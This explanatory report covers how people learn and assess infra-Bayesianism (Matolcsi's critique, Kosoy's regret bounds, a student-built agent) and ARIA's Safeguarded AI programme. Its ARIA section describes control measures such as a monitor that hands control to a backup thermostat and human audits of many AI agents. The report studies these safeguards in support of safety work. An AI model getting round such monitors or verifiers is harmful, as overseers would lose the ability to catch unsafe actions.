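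The translation seems possible. A commenter reported that Kosoy had said in person that the game-theoretic view basically works, and that she had a result about the equivalence. In her replies to Demski, she also pointed to a 2020 paper by Tian and others, whose result on zero-sum games can be read as a regret bound for an infra-Bayesian version of the Markov decision process. But the game picture fits best when an agent chooses its whole policy at the start. Scales and offsets matter when the agent updates on what it sees, so a complete translation would need some equivalent of them.

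### Community rewrites

Other people kept writing introductions from scratch. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* uses pictures and school mathematics to apply the update rule to someone who is looking for a phone in the dark, has two rival beliefs about where it is, and sees a blinking light. If the searcher does not care about outcomes that the light has made unlikely, the result is close to applying Bayes' theorem to each belief. If the searcher cares about them a great deal, the belief that explained the light badly can gain weight. The writer interpreted this as caution about disasters, and worried that random noise could badly disrupt it.

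The writer could do the calculation but had read part of Kosoy and Appel's motivation at least twice without following it. That motivation includes the coin example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, which needs only multiplication and addition, so advanced mathematics was probably not the only obstacle.

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation*, a May 2022 post, raised a different question about motivation, asking why one shouldn't keep ordinary Bayesian beliefs and change only the decision theory. All the post's examples were about decisions, and the reader asked for one in which the theory leads to better beliefs.

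In August 2023, three months after the bounty closed, another rewrite appeared that ran to about 12,000 words and kept the mathematics. Its writer complained that the notation in the original posts was often unclear or missing. The rewrite assumes some decision theory, basic topology and linear algebra, and a little measure theory. One commenter found even these prerequisites too much, having stopped following topology soon after the definition of an open set. The commenter guessed that an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a convex set of distributions, discards those it finds impossible and picks the option with the best worst case, but suspected this was wrong without knowing why. The guess is nearly right, but it leaves out how the agent revises the distributions that remain.

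### Gelb's series and the training programmes

Brittany Gelb, who had helped with the 2022 videos, published her own series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, in 2025. Her exposition of reinforcement learning came out in May and the one on credal sets in August. The series starts with the standard theory, so readers learn about policies, regret and traps (mistakes from which an agent can't recover) before they meet a set of distributions. They then see the same concepts generalised in a deliberately simple setting. Kosoy and Appel now prefer the series to their own introduction, which they admit was "not optimized for pedagogy". Gelb's series is clearer but covers less, since it leaves out the update rule.

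Instruction from a teacher is scarcer than written material. *Announcement learning theory online course* advertised a six-week course, at four hours a week, for people who knew the mathematics of an undergraduate major, with or without the degree. The lecturer, Gergely, had a mathematics PhD from Stanford and had worked with Kosoy for two years. The course covered classical learning theory, an early step towards infra-Bayesianism, but not infra-Bayesianism itself.

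Kosoy planned a mentorship programme, but she later added a note to *Gauging interest for a learning theoretic agenda mentorship* saying that it would not run that year for lack of funding. She instead referred applicants to the PIBBSS fellowship, a summer programme that pairs researchers with mentors in AI safety. She signed up to mentor there in 2026, and said that exceptional fellows might get a paid place at CORAL afterwards if there was money. Applications for that summer have closed.

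The organiser of a larger programme outside her group also found the preparation hard. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* (December 2025) reports that the programme attracted 298 applicants, about half with PhDs, but only around 15 took part. Writing guides to the various research tracks took far more reading and mathematics than the organiser expected, which helped delay the start by two weeks. Next time the organiser would begin with a reading list that includes Gelb's series and the 2022 exercises. This is weak evidence about infra-Bayesianism in particular, because the programme covered other subjects and the organiser also blamed a promise of personal feedback to the first 300 applicants.

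### Where the difficulty comes from

Some of the difficulty comes from the subject itself. Describing an agent that learns forever requires a theory of infinite histories, and proving regret bounds requires reinforcement learning theory in any notation. Parker and Garrod spent most of their 400 hours on exercises whose proofs depend on convex analysis, and different terminology would not change that.

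Revisions to infra-Bayesianism, such as the removal of signed measures, show that some of its difficulty was avoidable. One reply to Demski compared the framework with logical induction, whose technical details the commenter had also forgotten or never understood. The commenter could still get the main idea of logical induction from the short version of the paper or from a talk, and wanted a similar introduction to infra-Bayesianism in five to fifteen pages. But logical induction was finished, while an introduction to infra-Bayesianism could go out of date before its author had finished writing it. Appel's plan to write a textbook and keep updating it was a reasonable response, though it committed him to open-ended work.

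Some people who could have managed the proofs seem to have been put off because they saw too little reason to learn the theory. The mathematician who replied to Demski said that the effort might not be worthwhile, not that the topology was too hard. A functional analysis textbook can assume that its readers want to learn the subject, as Appel remarked about his exercises, but a theory with no applications yet can't.

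The shortage of teachers made all of this worse. Kosoy and Appel answered questions on Discord, Appel supervised the fellows who polished the exercises, and Kosoy checked several of the videos. This left them less time to work on the theory, and their group had only two or three paid members. Most of the volunteers who wrote introductions worked alone and started from the realizability problem, so a newcomer in 2023 could find many explanations of that problem but very few of the later material.

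### How many people have gone on to publish

Kosoy and Appel produced the original theory and most of the results since. The clearest cases of other people publishing new work in the framework are Marcus Ogren, who added the non-monotonic version of infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2025, and a student team that built a small infra-Bayesian agent in 2026. Gelb, Parker, Garrod, Shimi and Matolcsi have written about the framework in enough detail to show that they learned a good part of it, but mainly to explain or assess it. This count is a minimum, because much of the work appears as forum posts, some under pseudonyms, and because researchers such as Tian may prove relevant theorems without using the framework's name.

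The number is small for six years of work and at least nine introductions, but that does not show that the mathematics kept everyone else out. Kosoy's group had money for very few posts, she asked for candidates who had already proved original theorems, and her training programme lost a year to a lack of funds. A capable mathematician who finished the exercises in 2022 would have found few jobs that used what they had learned.

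## What have people who learned infra-Bayesianism concluded about it?

David Matolcsi wrote the fullest account by someone who learned infra-Bayesianism and then left it, and it is mostly critical. In February 2023 he wrote that the framework addressed good questions but that researchers had proved little about them. Kosoy and Appel have since proved stronger theorems, and a group of newcomers has built a small working agent. Nobody has yet shown that the theory helps on a realistic problem.

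### Matolcsi's review

Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism for three and a half months under Kosoy in SERI MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced researchers. He had trained in pure mathematics and picked the alignment agenda closest to what he already knew. He later thought this was a poor way to choose a research topic, comparing himself to a man with a hammer looking for nails, and he had met other mathematicians who were choosing the same way. He wrote his review for himself six months earlier, when he was wondering whether to start.

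His main complaint was that there were few results. Kosoy and Appel's posts began by describing problems, and he assumed that the many formulas that followed solved a large part of them. Instead he found definitions, theory-building and some conjectures. He rarely found a useful property that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents and couldn't be proved for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which plans using Solomonoff induction. He did not blame Kosoy, since the problems were hard and basically two people had worked on them for a few years. He believed she agreed that there was no strong evidence yet that the framework would be especially fruitful.

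He judged infra-Bayesianism separately on each weakness of AIXI. It does nothing to reduce the enormous amount of data AIXI needs, and it has no account of traps, which he considered AIXI's most serious flaw as a model of a real agent. He thought it improved on AIXI's handling of realizability, though he couldn't tell by how much, and that it handled problems with predictors very well.

Matolcsi also doubted that a theory of ideal agents would help with real ones. The case for such a theory is that a strong system approximates an ideal that is easier to understand. For example, we can prove that perfect chess play avoids a four-move checkmate, and so expect a grandmaster to avoid it, without understanding the grandmaster's brain. Matolcsi replied that the first dangerous AI systems may be only about as close to the ideal as Napoleon was, and a better theory of optimal decisions would not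 have helped the British generals predict Napoleon's movements. Kosoy's agenda is to close this gap by building AI on principles that people understand, or by understanding deep learning well enough to see what ideal it approximates. Matolcsi expected opaque systems to arrive before anyone could build AI on such principles, and thought that even a very successful theory of deep learning would describe something quite unlike an ideal agent. If he is right, his objection applies to every theory of idealised agents, including logical induction, so it gives no reason to prefer another framework of the same kind.

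Matolcsi was harshest about infra-Bayesian physicalism, which he basically considered a failed framework. He found its questions the most interesting in the agenda, but he could not accept the monotonicity principle, under which no running computation can have negative value. An agent that follows this principle would create a hell in exchange for an ice cream, because it values the ice cream and assigns no negative value to the torment. Kosoy's best answer was that the universe is probably finite, so a hell takes up room that a heaven could have used. Matolcsi pointed out that such an agent would still enslave the Earth's population if that let it colonise space slightly sooner. It might also build a torture chamber if it had simulated every ordinary pleasure but not the joy of rescuing someone from one.

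He advised newcomers to choose a problem, try to solve it in their own way, and read the infra-Bayesian posts afterwards. He regretted not having spent even a few weeks doing this himself.

### What the theory could guarantee in 2023

The evidence for the complaint about results is in a technical companion to the review, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023). Matolcsi asked what anyone could prove about an agent whose hypotheses don't include its true environment. He concluded that the general guarantees were "pretty weak", though the theory might bring the question closer to an answer.

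He began with a conventional learner. In each round, an agent presses either a red button, which loses it 1 point, or a green button, which loses it nothing. It then sees a 0 or a 1 that doesn't depend on its choice. All its hypotheses are bandits, environments in which each observation depends only on the latest action and is drawn independently each time. One possible policy is to press red as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0, and to press green forever once the pattern breaks. If the observations are fair coin flips, the agent presses red twice on average. Two mistakes are negligible over many rounds, so standard theory counts this policy as a successful way to learn bandits. But if the observations always follow the pattern, the agent presses red forever.

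Adding hypotheses changes which sequences cause the problem but doesn't remove it. If the agent also considers every environment that a machine with finitely many states could produce, it has to handle alternation properly. But it may still press red whenever the 1s fall exactly on the square-free positions (those not divisible by any square number above 1), because none of its hypotheses makes that sequence likely. Matolcsi admitted that the example felt contrived, since it's hard to see why training would produce such a policy, but a guarantee has to exclude it and this one doesn't.

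An infra-Bayesian agent can do better here because its hypotheses can be partial rules, such as "every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, and the others may be anything." Suppose the agent loses 3 for each 1 it sees. Under this rule Murphy can put a 1 in two-thirds of the positions, so an agent that always presses green loses at most 2 per round. If the agent has the flaw, Murphy can produce the square-free sequence, which has a 1 in about 61% of positions. The agent then loses 1.82 per round from the 1s and 1 more from pressing red, for a total of 2.82. Its regret under the rule is 0.82 per round, so an agent that has learned the rule can't have the flaw, even though the rule describes the sequence only partly.

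The protection depends on having a suitable rule. If the agent's only hypothesis were that anything may happen, Murphy would do best to show a 1 every time, and the agent would lose 3 per round. That is worse for the agent than the square-free trick, so the flaw would add nothing to its regret.

Matolcsi illustrated this with a story about a hot stove. An agent has learned that the stove burns, and otherwise assumes that a malevolent power, Murphy, runs the world. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. None of its hypotheses explains why Murphy would allow so much good luck, so no guarantee covers what it does next, and it may touch the stove.

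Matolcsi thought that adding hypotheses such as "the stove burns, and everything else causes at most a certain average loss per round" would not repair this, because the average has to be taken over some period. No fixed period works in an environment whose runs of good and bad luck keep getting longer. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypotheses have to mention its lifespan, and then they can include one in which the stove burns for half a lifetime and afterwards turns things to gold. The agent could test that hypothesis only by burning itself for half its life.

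### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy answered that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, which it must do to learn at all. Matolcsi replied that his agent had already been burned many times, and that a change in the weather shouldn't cancel what it had learned. Kosoy accepted that a regret bound alone doesn't stop the agent from touching the stove. But she expected that a natural algorithm would choose a hypothesis that still seemed plausible and follow the best policy for it, so the agent would touch the stove only if that was part of the best policy for some plausible hypothesis.

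Kosoy then tried to state a stronger requirement that would rule out touching the stove, but withdrew it. The problem was that two partial rules can both be true of the same world when one is a more detailed version of the other, and there may be no policy that is best for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch the stove, since it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit. Matolcsi was right about what the theorems guarantee, but Kosoy's answer seems better on whether a sensible agent would actually behave this way.

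Their larger disagreement was about whether a usable list of rules exists. Matolcsi suspected that the rules would have to be infeasibly detailed before the agent stopped being surprised. Kosoy thought it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable. Simple algorithms such as deep learning already work across very different subjects, and she thought the existence of such a prior was probably the mathematical reason. Neither had a theorem to support their view, and the practical value of infra-Bayesianism depends heavily on who is right.

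Other readers focused on the theory's best-liked feature, its handling of predictors. One objected that the Nirvana rule builds in its designers' preferred answer by attaching an infinite reward to the cases they want the agent to ignore. Kosoy answered that the rule was a detail. She said the advance was that an infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches the best reward in repeated games against a predictor if the game is pseudocausal, whereas a conventional learning agent can fail to. As evidence that practical algorithms were possible, she mentioned a paper on bandits that she was about to finish.

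### Regret bounds since the review

Matolcsi hoped someone would write a follow-up in a year or two to check whether there were more results that felt like satisfactory answers, whether anyone better understood performance in general environments, and whether infra-Bayesian physicalism still included the monotonicity principle.

The promised paper became a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, called arms. In the standard problem, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. In Kosoy's version, each arm has a credal set that the agent doesn't know, and in every round an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set. Regret compares the agent's rewards with the most that a fully informed agent could guarantee. If one arm guarantees an average of 0.4 and the other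 0.3, an agent averaging 0.4 has no regret, even if the second arm would have averaged 0.7 against that adversary.

Her algorithm adapts a standard method for bandits, which always picks the arm that looks best on an optimistic estimate. The agent either earns the most it can or learns that the estimate was wrong, which shrinks its uncertainty and can't happen too often. For certain classes of hypotheses with linear relationships, she proved that total regret over *N* rounds grows roughly as the square root of *N*, so average regret per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. She also proved lower bounds for some special cases.

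Kosoy's theorem is general, but it gives a weaker bound than existing results on ordinary linear bandits, where the expected reward of an arm is a linear function of *D* features. Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade had already shown that regret over *N* rounds can be kept to the order of *D*√*N*, ignoring logarithms, and that no algorithm can do better. Kosoy's bound is of order *D*²√*N*. With ten features, it needs a hundred times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret, so someone who only needs to solve ordinary linear bandits gains nothing by switching. Bounds like these mainly show how regret grows. Even the older one, with the constants that Kosoy quotes and rewards between −1 and 1, guarantees nothing for ten features until about 650 million rounds.

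Appel and Kosoy went further in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which they announced on the forum as infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory. They extended an existing theory of interactive learning, which covers bandits and reinforcement learning, by letting each hypothesis assign a convex set of distributions to each decision. Their upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to determine which problems an agent can learn with regret growing more slowly than some power of *N* below 1. They also improved on the best earlier bounds for robust versions of linear bandits and of reinforcement learning with finitely many states. They did not try to make the algorithms efficient.

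Together these papers go a long way towards meeting Matolcsi's first request. They prove theorems about agents whose hypotheses leave part of the world open, including how quickly such agents learn. His second request remains mostly unmet. The theorems still assume that one of the agent's partial rules is true, and they don't settle whether a list of rules that a computer could handle would be broad enough. Ogren's non-monotonic version of physicalism now addresses the third. Matolcsi had thought the monotonicity principle too deeply embedded to remove without changing the whole framework. That now looks too pessimistic, though the few people who know both versions are best placed to judge how much of the original theory survives the change.

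### The first working agent

In May 2026 fourteen participants in SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and their mentor Paul Rapoport built and released the first infra-Bayesian learning agent. An infradistribution is usually an infinite set, so Aryal and colleagues stored only its corners, as one can store a polygon by listing its vertices. The update rule maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners, and the program only has to revise the existing ones. In each round the agent finds the worst case for each candidate policy, acts on the policy whose worst case is best, and updates.

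The first test checked the code. With a single affine measure, the agent should behave exactly like a Bayesian, and their curves coincided on four bandit problems. In another test, one arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities could change every round for unknown reasons. The agent always chose the second arm, whose payout probability is never below 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it to Bayesians who were certain of one particular pair of probabilities, some of whom chose the first arm and risked a payout probability of 0.3. They point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have chosen the second arm, since its average is 0.6 against 0.5. The agent learns nothing in this test and would stay with the second arm even if the first kept paying more.

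Aryal and colleagues also gave the agent Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent switched at that point. It had been told the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this confirms that the program calculates correctly but doesn't test learning. Evidential decision theory also recommends one box here, though they think it does so for the wrong reason.

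The trap bandit is the only one of these tests in which the agent learns under Knightian uncertainty. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If the world is risky, the 0.7 arm also occasionally loses 1,000, which never happens if the world is safe. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky.

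| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, starts at 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, starts at 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, starts at 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These numbers are easier to read as counts of mistakes. They are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. In a risky world, each pull of that arm then adds 9.6 to expected regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once, identified it and avoided it afterward. The badly misinformed Bayesian pulled it more than 60 times. In a safe world, a wrong choice adds only 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 means it chose the worse arm in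 99 rounds out of 100. It had found the better arm but avoided it in case it was trapped.

The comparison also depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior is. With the same figures, the higher-reward arm has an expected value of 0.7 − 10*q* for an agent that gives the risky world probability *q*. That is less than the other arm's 0.3 whenever *q* is above 4%, so a Bayesian who started at 5% or 50% would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian. The experiment therefore shows that Knightian uncertainty protects an agent from a very overconfident prior, and how much reward it gives up when the world is safe. When catastrophes are this bad, a designer who thought to include the risky world would have to be remarkably confident to give it only 1%. The infra-Bayesian agent has the advantage only if the designer is that confident or has no idea what probability to assign.

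Aryal and colleagues report that the agent still handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, a small number of hypotheses and no changing state, so its actions never affect the situation it faces next. Its regret also still grows linearly with the number of rounds. This doesn't contradict Kosoy's square-root bound, because the students measured regret against the best policy for someone who knew the true world, while Kosoy measures it against what an informed agent could guarantee. By her measure, an agent that always takes the second arm in the interval test has no regret.

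### Who gets heard

Matolcsi reported that, according to Kosoy, only three people in the world fully understood the original posts. A commenter asked who the third was, besides Kosoy and Appel. If the count was right, two of the three people best able to judge the theory in early 2023 had invented it. They had done all the work of learning it and had the most reason to think well of it. Their judgement may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check it.

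Someone who finds the theory unpromising after a week usually has little reason to say so, because she has nothing to publish and anyone who knows the subject better can tell her that she missed the point. Useful criticism takes far more work. Matolcsi's two posts take about an hour to read in total and came out of months of study. *Infra-Bayesianism* indexes about 70 posts, and only three have openly critical titles. Two of those are by Matolcsi, and the third, from July 2025, has a score of −15 from readers' votes. Titles are a crude measure, and many of the 70 posts are proofs or exercises that take no position. Still, a newcomer browsing the list would find many explanations of the framework but almost no accounts of why people gave it up.

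The opinions of people who haven't learned it are easier to find but less informative. In a discussion of AI forecasting, *Probabilities Prioritization and Bayesian Mindset*, one participant recommended infra-Bayesianism as very relevant but admitted having spent little time on it. The reader who objected to the Nirvana rule decided, after Kosoy's answer, that their philosophical approaches differed too much for close study to be worthwhile. That may have been sensible, but it means the people who go on to study the framework already tend to share its assumptions. Matolcsi's readers also mostly seem to have preferred the general argument, since the review has 109 points on the same index and its technical companion has nine.

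The judgment of someone who learns a framework and then leaves it is unusually informative, because he understands it and has no further work in it to protect. Matolcsi had just spent months on infra-Bayesianism, which gave him a reason to be kind about it, yet he told others not to begin as he had. His review may still be biased. He liked and thanked his mentor, which may have softened it, and a person who has decided to leave may look harder for reasons. The best check is whether his objections hold up in detail. His objection to the monotonicity principle was serious enough that someone in Kosoy's circle built a new version of the theory without it, and Kosoy conceded the narrow point about the stove.

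He didn't stop working on infra-Bayesianism immediately. In April 2023 he published an argument that ordinary infra-Bayesianism also leads to the monotonicity principle, given one fairly natural assumption. He also published the non-technical explanation that won most of the 2023 bounty. But he had already written in his review that he planned to look at other approaches to alignment and preferred AI that accepts correction to AI that maximises a value. He also thought he might one day try to develop his own theory to address the questions behind physicalism.

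One such review can't represent everyone who left. Others may have left because the money ran out or they found a better job, so their silence doesn't show what they thought of the mathematics. A more promising approach is to state results so that people who never learned the framework can judge them. Any specialist in bandits can check Kosoy's thesis, which she wrote under the learning theorist Shai Shalev-Shwartz, without knowing what an infradistribution is, and a workshop on reinforcement learning accepted the students' paper. Outsiders can assess the regret bounds and small experiments this way, but physicalism, which Matolcsi criticized most harshly, still has to be judged in its own notation. He reported that its standard objects are probability distributions over convex sets of distributions over sets of sets of computations, and that he struggled to work out even the simplest example.

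## What mathematics is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme building, and who is meant to use it?

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is funding a common language in which people and machines can describe systems as different as a power grid and an epidemic, specify what counts as safe, and prove that an AI system meets that specification. Most of the mathematics comes from category theory, the study of how structures and the maps between them combine. In 2024 ARIA expected teams of human experts to write in this language, with AI systems joining later. By May 2026 it expected AI agents to be the main users, with people checking that the specifications were the right ones.

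### World model, safety specification and verifier

Suppose an AI system controls the heating of a hospital ward. Guaranteed safe AI would need three components. The world model describes how heat moves between the heater, the ward and the outside air, and what weather to allow for. The safety specification might require a less than one in 10,000 chance that the ward leaves its permitted temperature range in the next day. The verifier is a program that checks a proof that the system's plan meets the specification under everything the world model allows.

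Specifications are difficult to write because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a general rule against harming people needs formal definitions of both harm and causation. Theorists have proposed some, but defining harm for one setting is often easier, as with the ward's temperature limits. Dalrymple and colleagues would also allow several specifications at once, and they want the public to deliberate collectively and decide how much risk is acceptable.

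The verifier is the easiest component to trust because checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one may take enormous effort. But its guarantee holds only if the world model is right. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, a co-author of Dalrymple's who now directs the ARIA programme, describes two ways to reduce the risk that it's wrong. First, a monitor can compare sensor readings with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup when they disagree. Second, the backup can make the proof easier, because the verifier then has to show only that an ordinary thermostat could still bring the ward back within its limits after the AI system's next step or two. If the verifier can't show this, the thermostat takes over at once.

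### One language for many kinds of model

ARIA originally divided the programme into tools (TA1), machine learning (TA2, since cancelled) and applications (TA3). It began with TA1.1, the theory behind the tools. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA's call for TA1.1 proposals, says that most of the programme's plan depended on whether this work made progress.

A power grid shows why the existing modelling languages are not enough. Engineers describe its currents and voltages with differential equations. Those equations change when a circuit breaker opens or closes, so the breaker needs a hybrid automaton, which has a set of modes and separate equations for each. Random line failures suit a Markov process, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. Repair crews and spare parts suit a Petri net, a diagram in which events use up tokens in some places and produce them in others.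 Good tools exist for each of these, but a blackout can involve all four.

ARIA asked for one language that could express and connect these and many other kinds of model, and it cared more about short descriptions than fast computation. One model's output might set another's parameters, two models might run side by side and agree at a shared boundary, or a system might move between models as its circumstances change. ARIA also wanted a way to state that a simple model is a safe summary of a detailed one. It wanted an engineer who replaces a single transformer to have to repair only the parts of the proof that depend on it.

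The language must also combine ordinary probabilities, such as a circuit breaker's failure rate, with Knightian uncertainty about, for example, the electricity demand of an unbuilt factory. ARIA suggested credal sets as a baseline for handling both, so Vanessa Kosoy's work was a natural candidate for funding.

The intended result is one dissertation-length document that defines the language. ARIA compared its best case to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind the database language SQL. The comparison is ambitious, but it suggests that ARIA hoped to reach people who would use the language without reading the theory, just as most people who query a database have never read Codd.

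### Why category theory

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for joining two arrows end to end. The objects might be types of quantity, such as voltages or stock levels, and the arrows might be processes that turn one into another. The objects can be of any kind, so a theorem about joining arrows applies to both circuits and supply chains.

In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's current thesis, Ammann justifies the choice by this generality. Petri nets, hybrid automata and electronic circuits are all diagrams in the categorical sense, meaning collections of objects related by rules, so one foundation could cover all of them. Starting from any single existing language would limit the applications. She calls the choice a bet. ARIA's 2024 call also welcomed other approaches if they fitted well with probability and causal modelling.

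Models compose when the behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviour of its parts and how they are connected. Proofs compose when proofs about the parts can likewise be combined into a proof about the whole. A hundred components with ten states each have 10¹⁰⁰ combined states, far too many to check one by one. If proofs compose, checking the hundred components and their connections is enough.

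With ARIA funding, Capucci and Myers (2026) built a version of this in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which is decades old, gives each component an assumption about what it receives and a guarantee about what it delivers. For example, suppose a battery is safe while its charge is between 20% and 80%. Its certificate shows that if the charge is in that range, the voltage stays within stated limits, and if the charger also behaves as assumed, the charge will still be in range a moment later. If a motor's certificate assumes only that the voltage stays within those limits, the two certificates combine into one for the pair.

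Capucci and Myers noticed that a certificate has almost the same form as the machine it describes. A machine consists of a rule for its next state and a rule for its output, and a certificate consists of a proof about each rule. The operation that wires machines together can therefore also wire their certificates together. Capucci and Myers also give a rule for turning a simple machine's certificate into one for a more detailed machine, which applies when the detailed machine maps onto the simple one in a way that respects its behaviour.

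### A worked example

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that is zero at a system's resting point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system runs. People usually picture it as stored energy. Finding one shows that the resting point is stable, without the need to solve the system's equations. *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* (2025), a separate attempt to put Lyapunov theory into categorical terms, describes it as the most powerful method for checking the stability of nonlinear systems.

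In the hospital ward, let *x* be the number of degrees by which the heater is off its target and *y* the number by which the ward is off. Let *a* be a disturbance in the heater's power supply. Suppose that

rate of change of *x* = −*x* + *a*  
rate of change of *y* = −*y* + *x*/2.

For the heater, we can use *x*². Its rate of change is −2*x*² + 2*xa*, which is at most *a*² − *x*² because 2*xa* is never more than *x*² + *a*². For the ward, we can use *y*². Its rate of change is −2*y*² + *xy*, which is at most *x*²/4 − *y*² because *xy* is never more than *x*²/4 + *y*². The *x*²/4 term is the ward's assumption about its interface with the heater, a limit on how strongly the heater can affect it.

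The two proofs can be joined by comparing what the heater loses with what it passes on. The heater loses at least *x*², minus whatever the power supply puts in, and passes on at most a quarter of *x*². So the rate of change of *x*² + *y*² is at most *a*² − ¾(*x*² + *y*²). If the disturbance never exceeds 0.1, the sum eventually settles at about 0.013 or less, and neither temperature stays more than about 0.12 degrees off target. Capucci and Myers call the amount used up at the interface the slack, and the combined proof works only if the parts lose more than this.

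The check can fail for a stable system. If the heater affects the ward four times as strongly, so that the second equation has 2*x* in place of *x*/2, the heater passes on up to 4*x*² and loses only *x*². The pair is still stable, and using 8*x*² for the heater proves it, because the rate of change of 8*x*² + *y*² is at most 8*a*² − 4*x*² − *y*². A person or a program has to find that multiple. If the ward also affects the heater with strength 2, the pair becomes unstable. When both are one degree too warm, each loses one unit of heat and gains two, so both get hotter. No choice of multiples will then make the check succeed, even though each part is stable alone.

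This example needs only school calculus. Control theorists already knew that stable systems of this type stay stable when one feeds into the next, and Capucci and Myers cite that result. Their contribution is to express it in the same algebra as the battery and the motor. The general method they use for discrete machines does not cover Lyapunov functions, so they had to construct that case separately. They leave practical software to future work.

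### The funded projects

ARIA planned to spend up to £3.5 million on TA1.1 in its first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. It estimated another £1.9 million for a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026. Together these come to about 9% of the programme's £59 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the theory teams lists 22 projects, so if ARIA kept to its first-year budget, the average award was at most about £160,000. By August 2026, the programme page listed 15 projects as active and seven, including Kosoy's, as closed.

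The projects range from pure category theory to methods that a software engineer might use within a few years. The last column of the table is a judgement based on ARIA's published aims.

| Project lead | Aim | Likely users outside the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Mirco Giacobbe, Birmingham | Certificates that a random process meets a specification over time | People who verify randomised programs and controllers |
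| Radu Calinescu, York | A framework for building and checking probabilistic models | Engineers of systems with uncertain parts |
| Nobuko Yoshida, Oxford | Rules that keep communicating components to a protocol, with probabilities | Programmers of distributed systems |
| Vanessa Kosoy, ALTER | Learning from partly specified hypotheses, with regret bounds | Learning theorists |
| Sam Staton, Oxford | A categorical account of imprecise probability and random dynamics | Theorists of probabilistic programming |
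| David Jaz Myers, Topos Research UK | A theory of how systems of different kinds fit together | Applied category theorists |
| Nicola Gambino, Manchester | The structure of profunctors, a generalised kind of map between categories | Pure category theorists |

Giacobbe's certificates are the clearest case of a result that outsiders could use, because they can be used to verify a randomised program without the rest of ARIA's language. Much of the value of Myers's theory depends on other teams adopting it. ARIA requires all the TA1 work to be open source and free of patents, which removes the legal obstacles to using it, but users must still learn the mathematics. ARIA also planned to survey the teams confidentially twice a year, asking whether others in the programme used their results and whether anyone outside was excited about them. Such a survey encourages teams to build on one another's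 work, which the common language needs, but it may also draw them towards concepts that only the programme uses.

### Who has to learn it

ARIA did not expect any one team to know all the mathematics in its call, and it saw the lack of shared knowledge between modelling communities as part of the problem. The categorical part is easier to start learning than infra-Bayesianism because textbooks already existed. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018), by Brendan Fong and David Spivak, is on Ammann's reading list, and Spivak belongs to Myers's team. According to *What is Applied Category Theory?* (2018), a set of introductory notes, the book assumes no knowledge of the subject, and John Baez taught a free online course from it.

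The research itself is much more specialised. Capucci and Myers's main result concerns "symmetric monoidal loose right modules", a term few mathematicians outside category theory could define. In its 2024 call, ARIA said it was interested in people who would make videos and interactive tutorials about the more "arcane" concepts, so that more engineers could use the results. None of the 22 project descriptions is mainly about teaching.

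An epidemiologist or a grid engineer should not need to know any of this mathematics. The Topos Institute's CatColab, which Ammann also lists, is a shared online environment for building formal models, and a tool of this kind can hide the category theory from its users. These experts would still have to learn to write a model precisely enough for a machine to use. In April 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still described AI mainly as an assistant that would help them write and review models.

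Ammann now expects the heaviest users to be AI agents, and under TA1.2 ARIA is paying for infrastructure designed around them. It would store models and proofs as structured objects, not text files, so that agents could search and edit them directly. The database could reject any new entry that lacked a valid proof. Many agents would work in parallel on their own copies, and when two copies conflicted, the system would identify the constraint that combining them broke. If this works, it will matter much less that people find the language hard to write, because agents will do most of the work of learning it.

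People would still have to decide what to prove. Ammann recognises that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Under TA1.3, ARIA funds tools to help people examine both, for instance by showing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She hopes a small team could then steer and audit a much larger group of agents. The auditors would need to learn less than the people who write a model, but enough to notice when a precise specification is wrong.

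### What AI provers change for a newcomer

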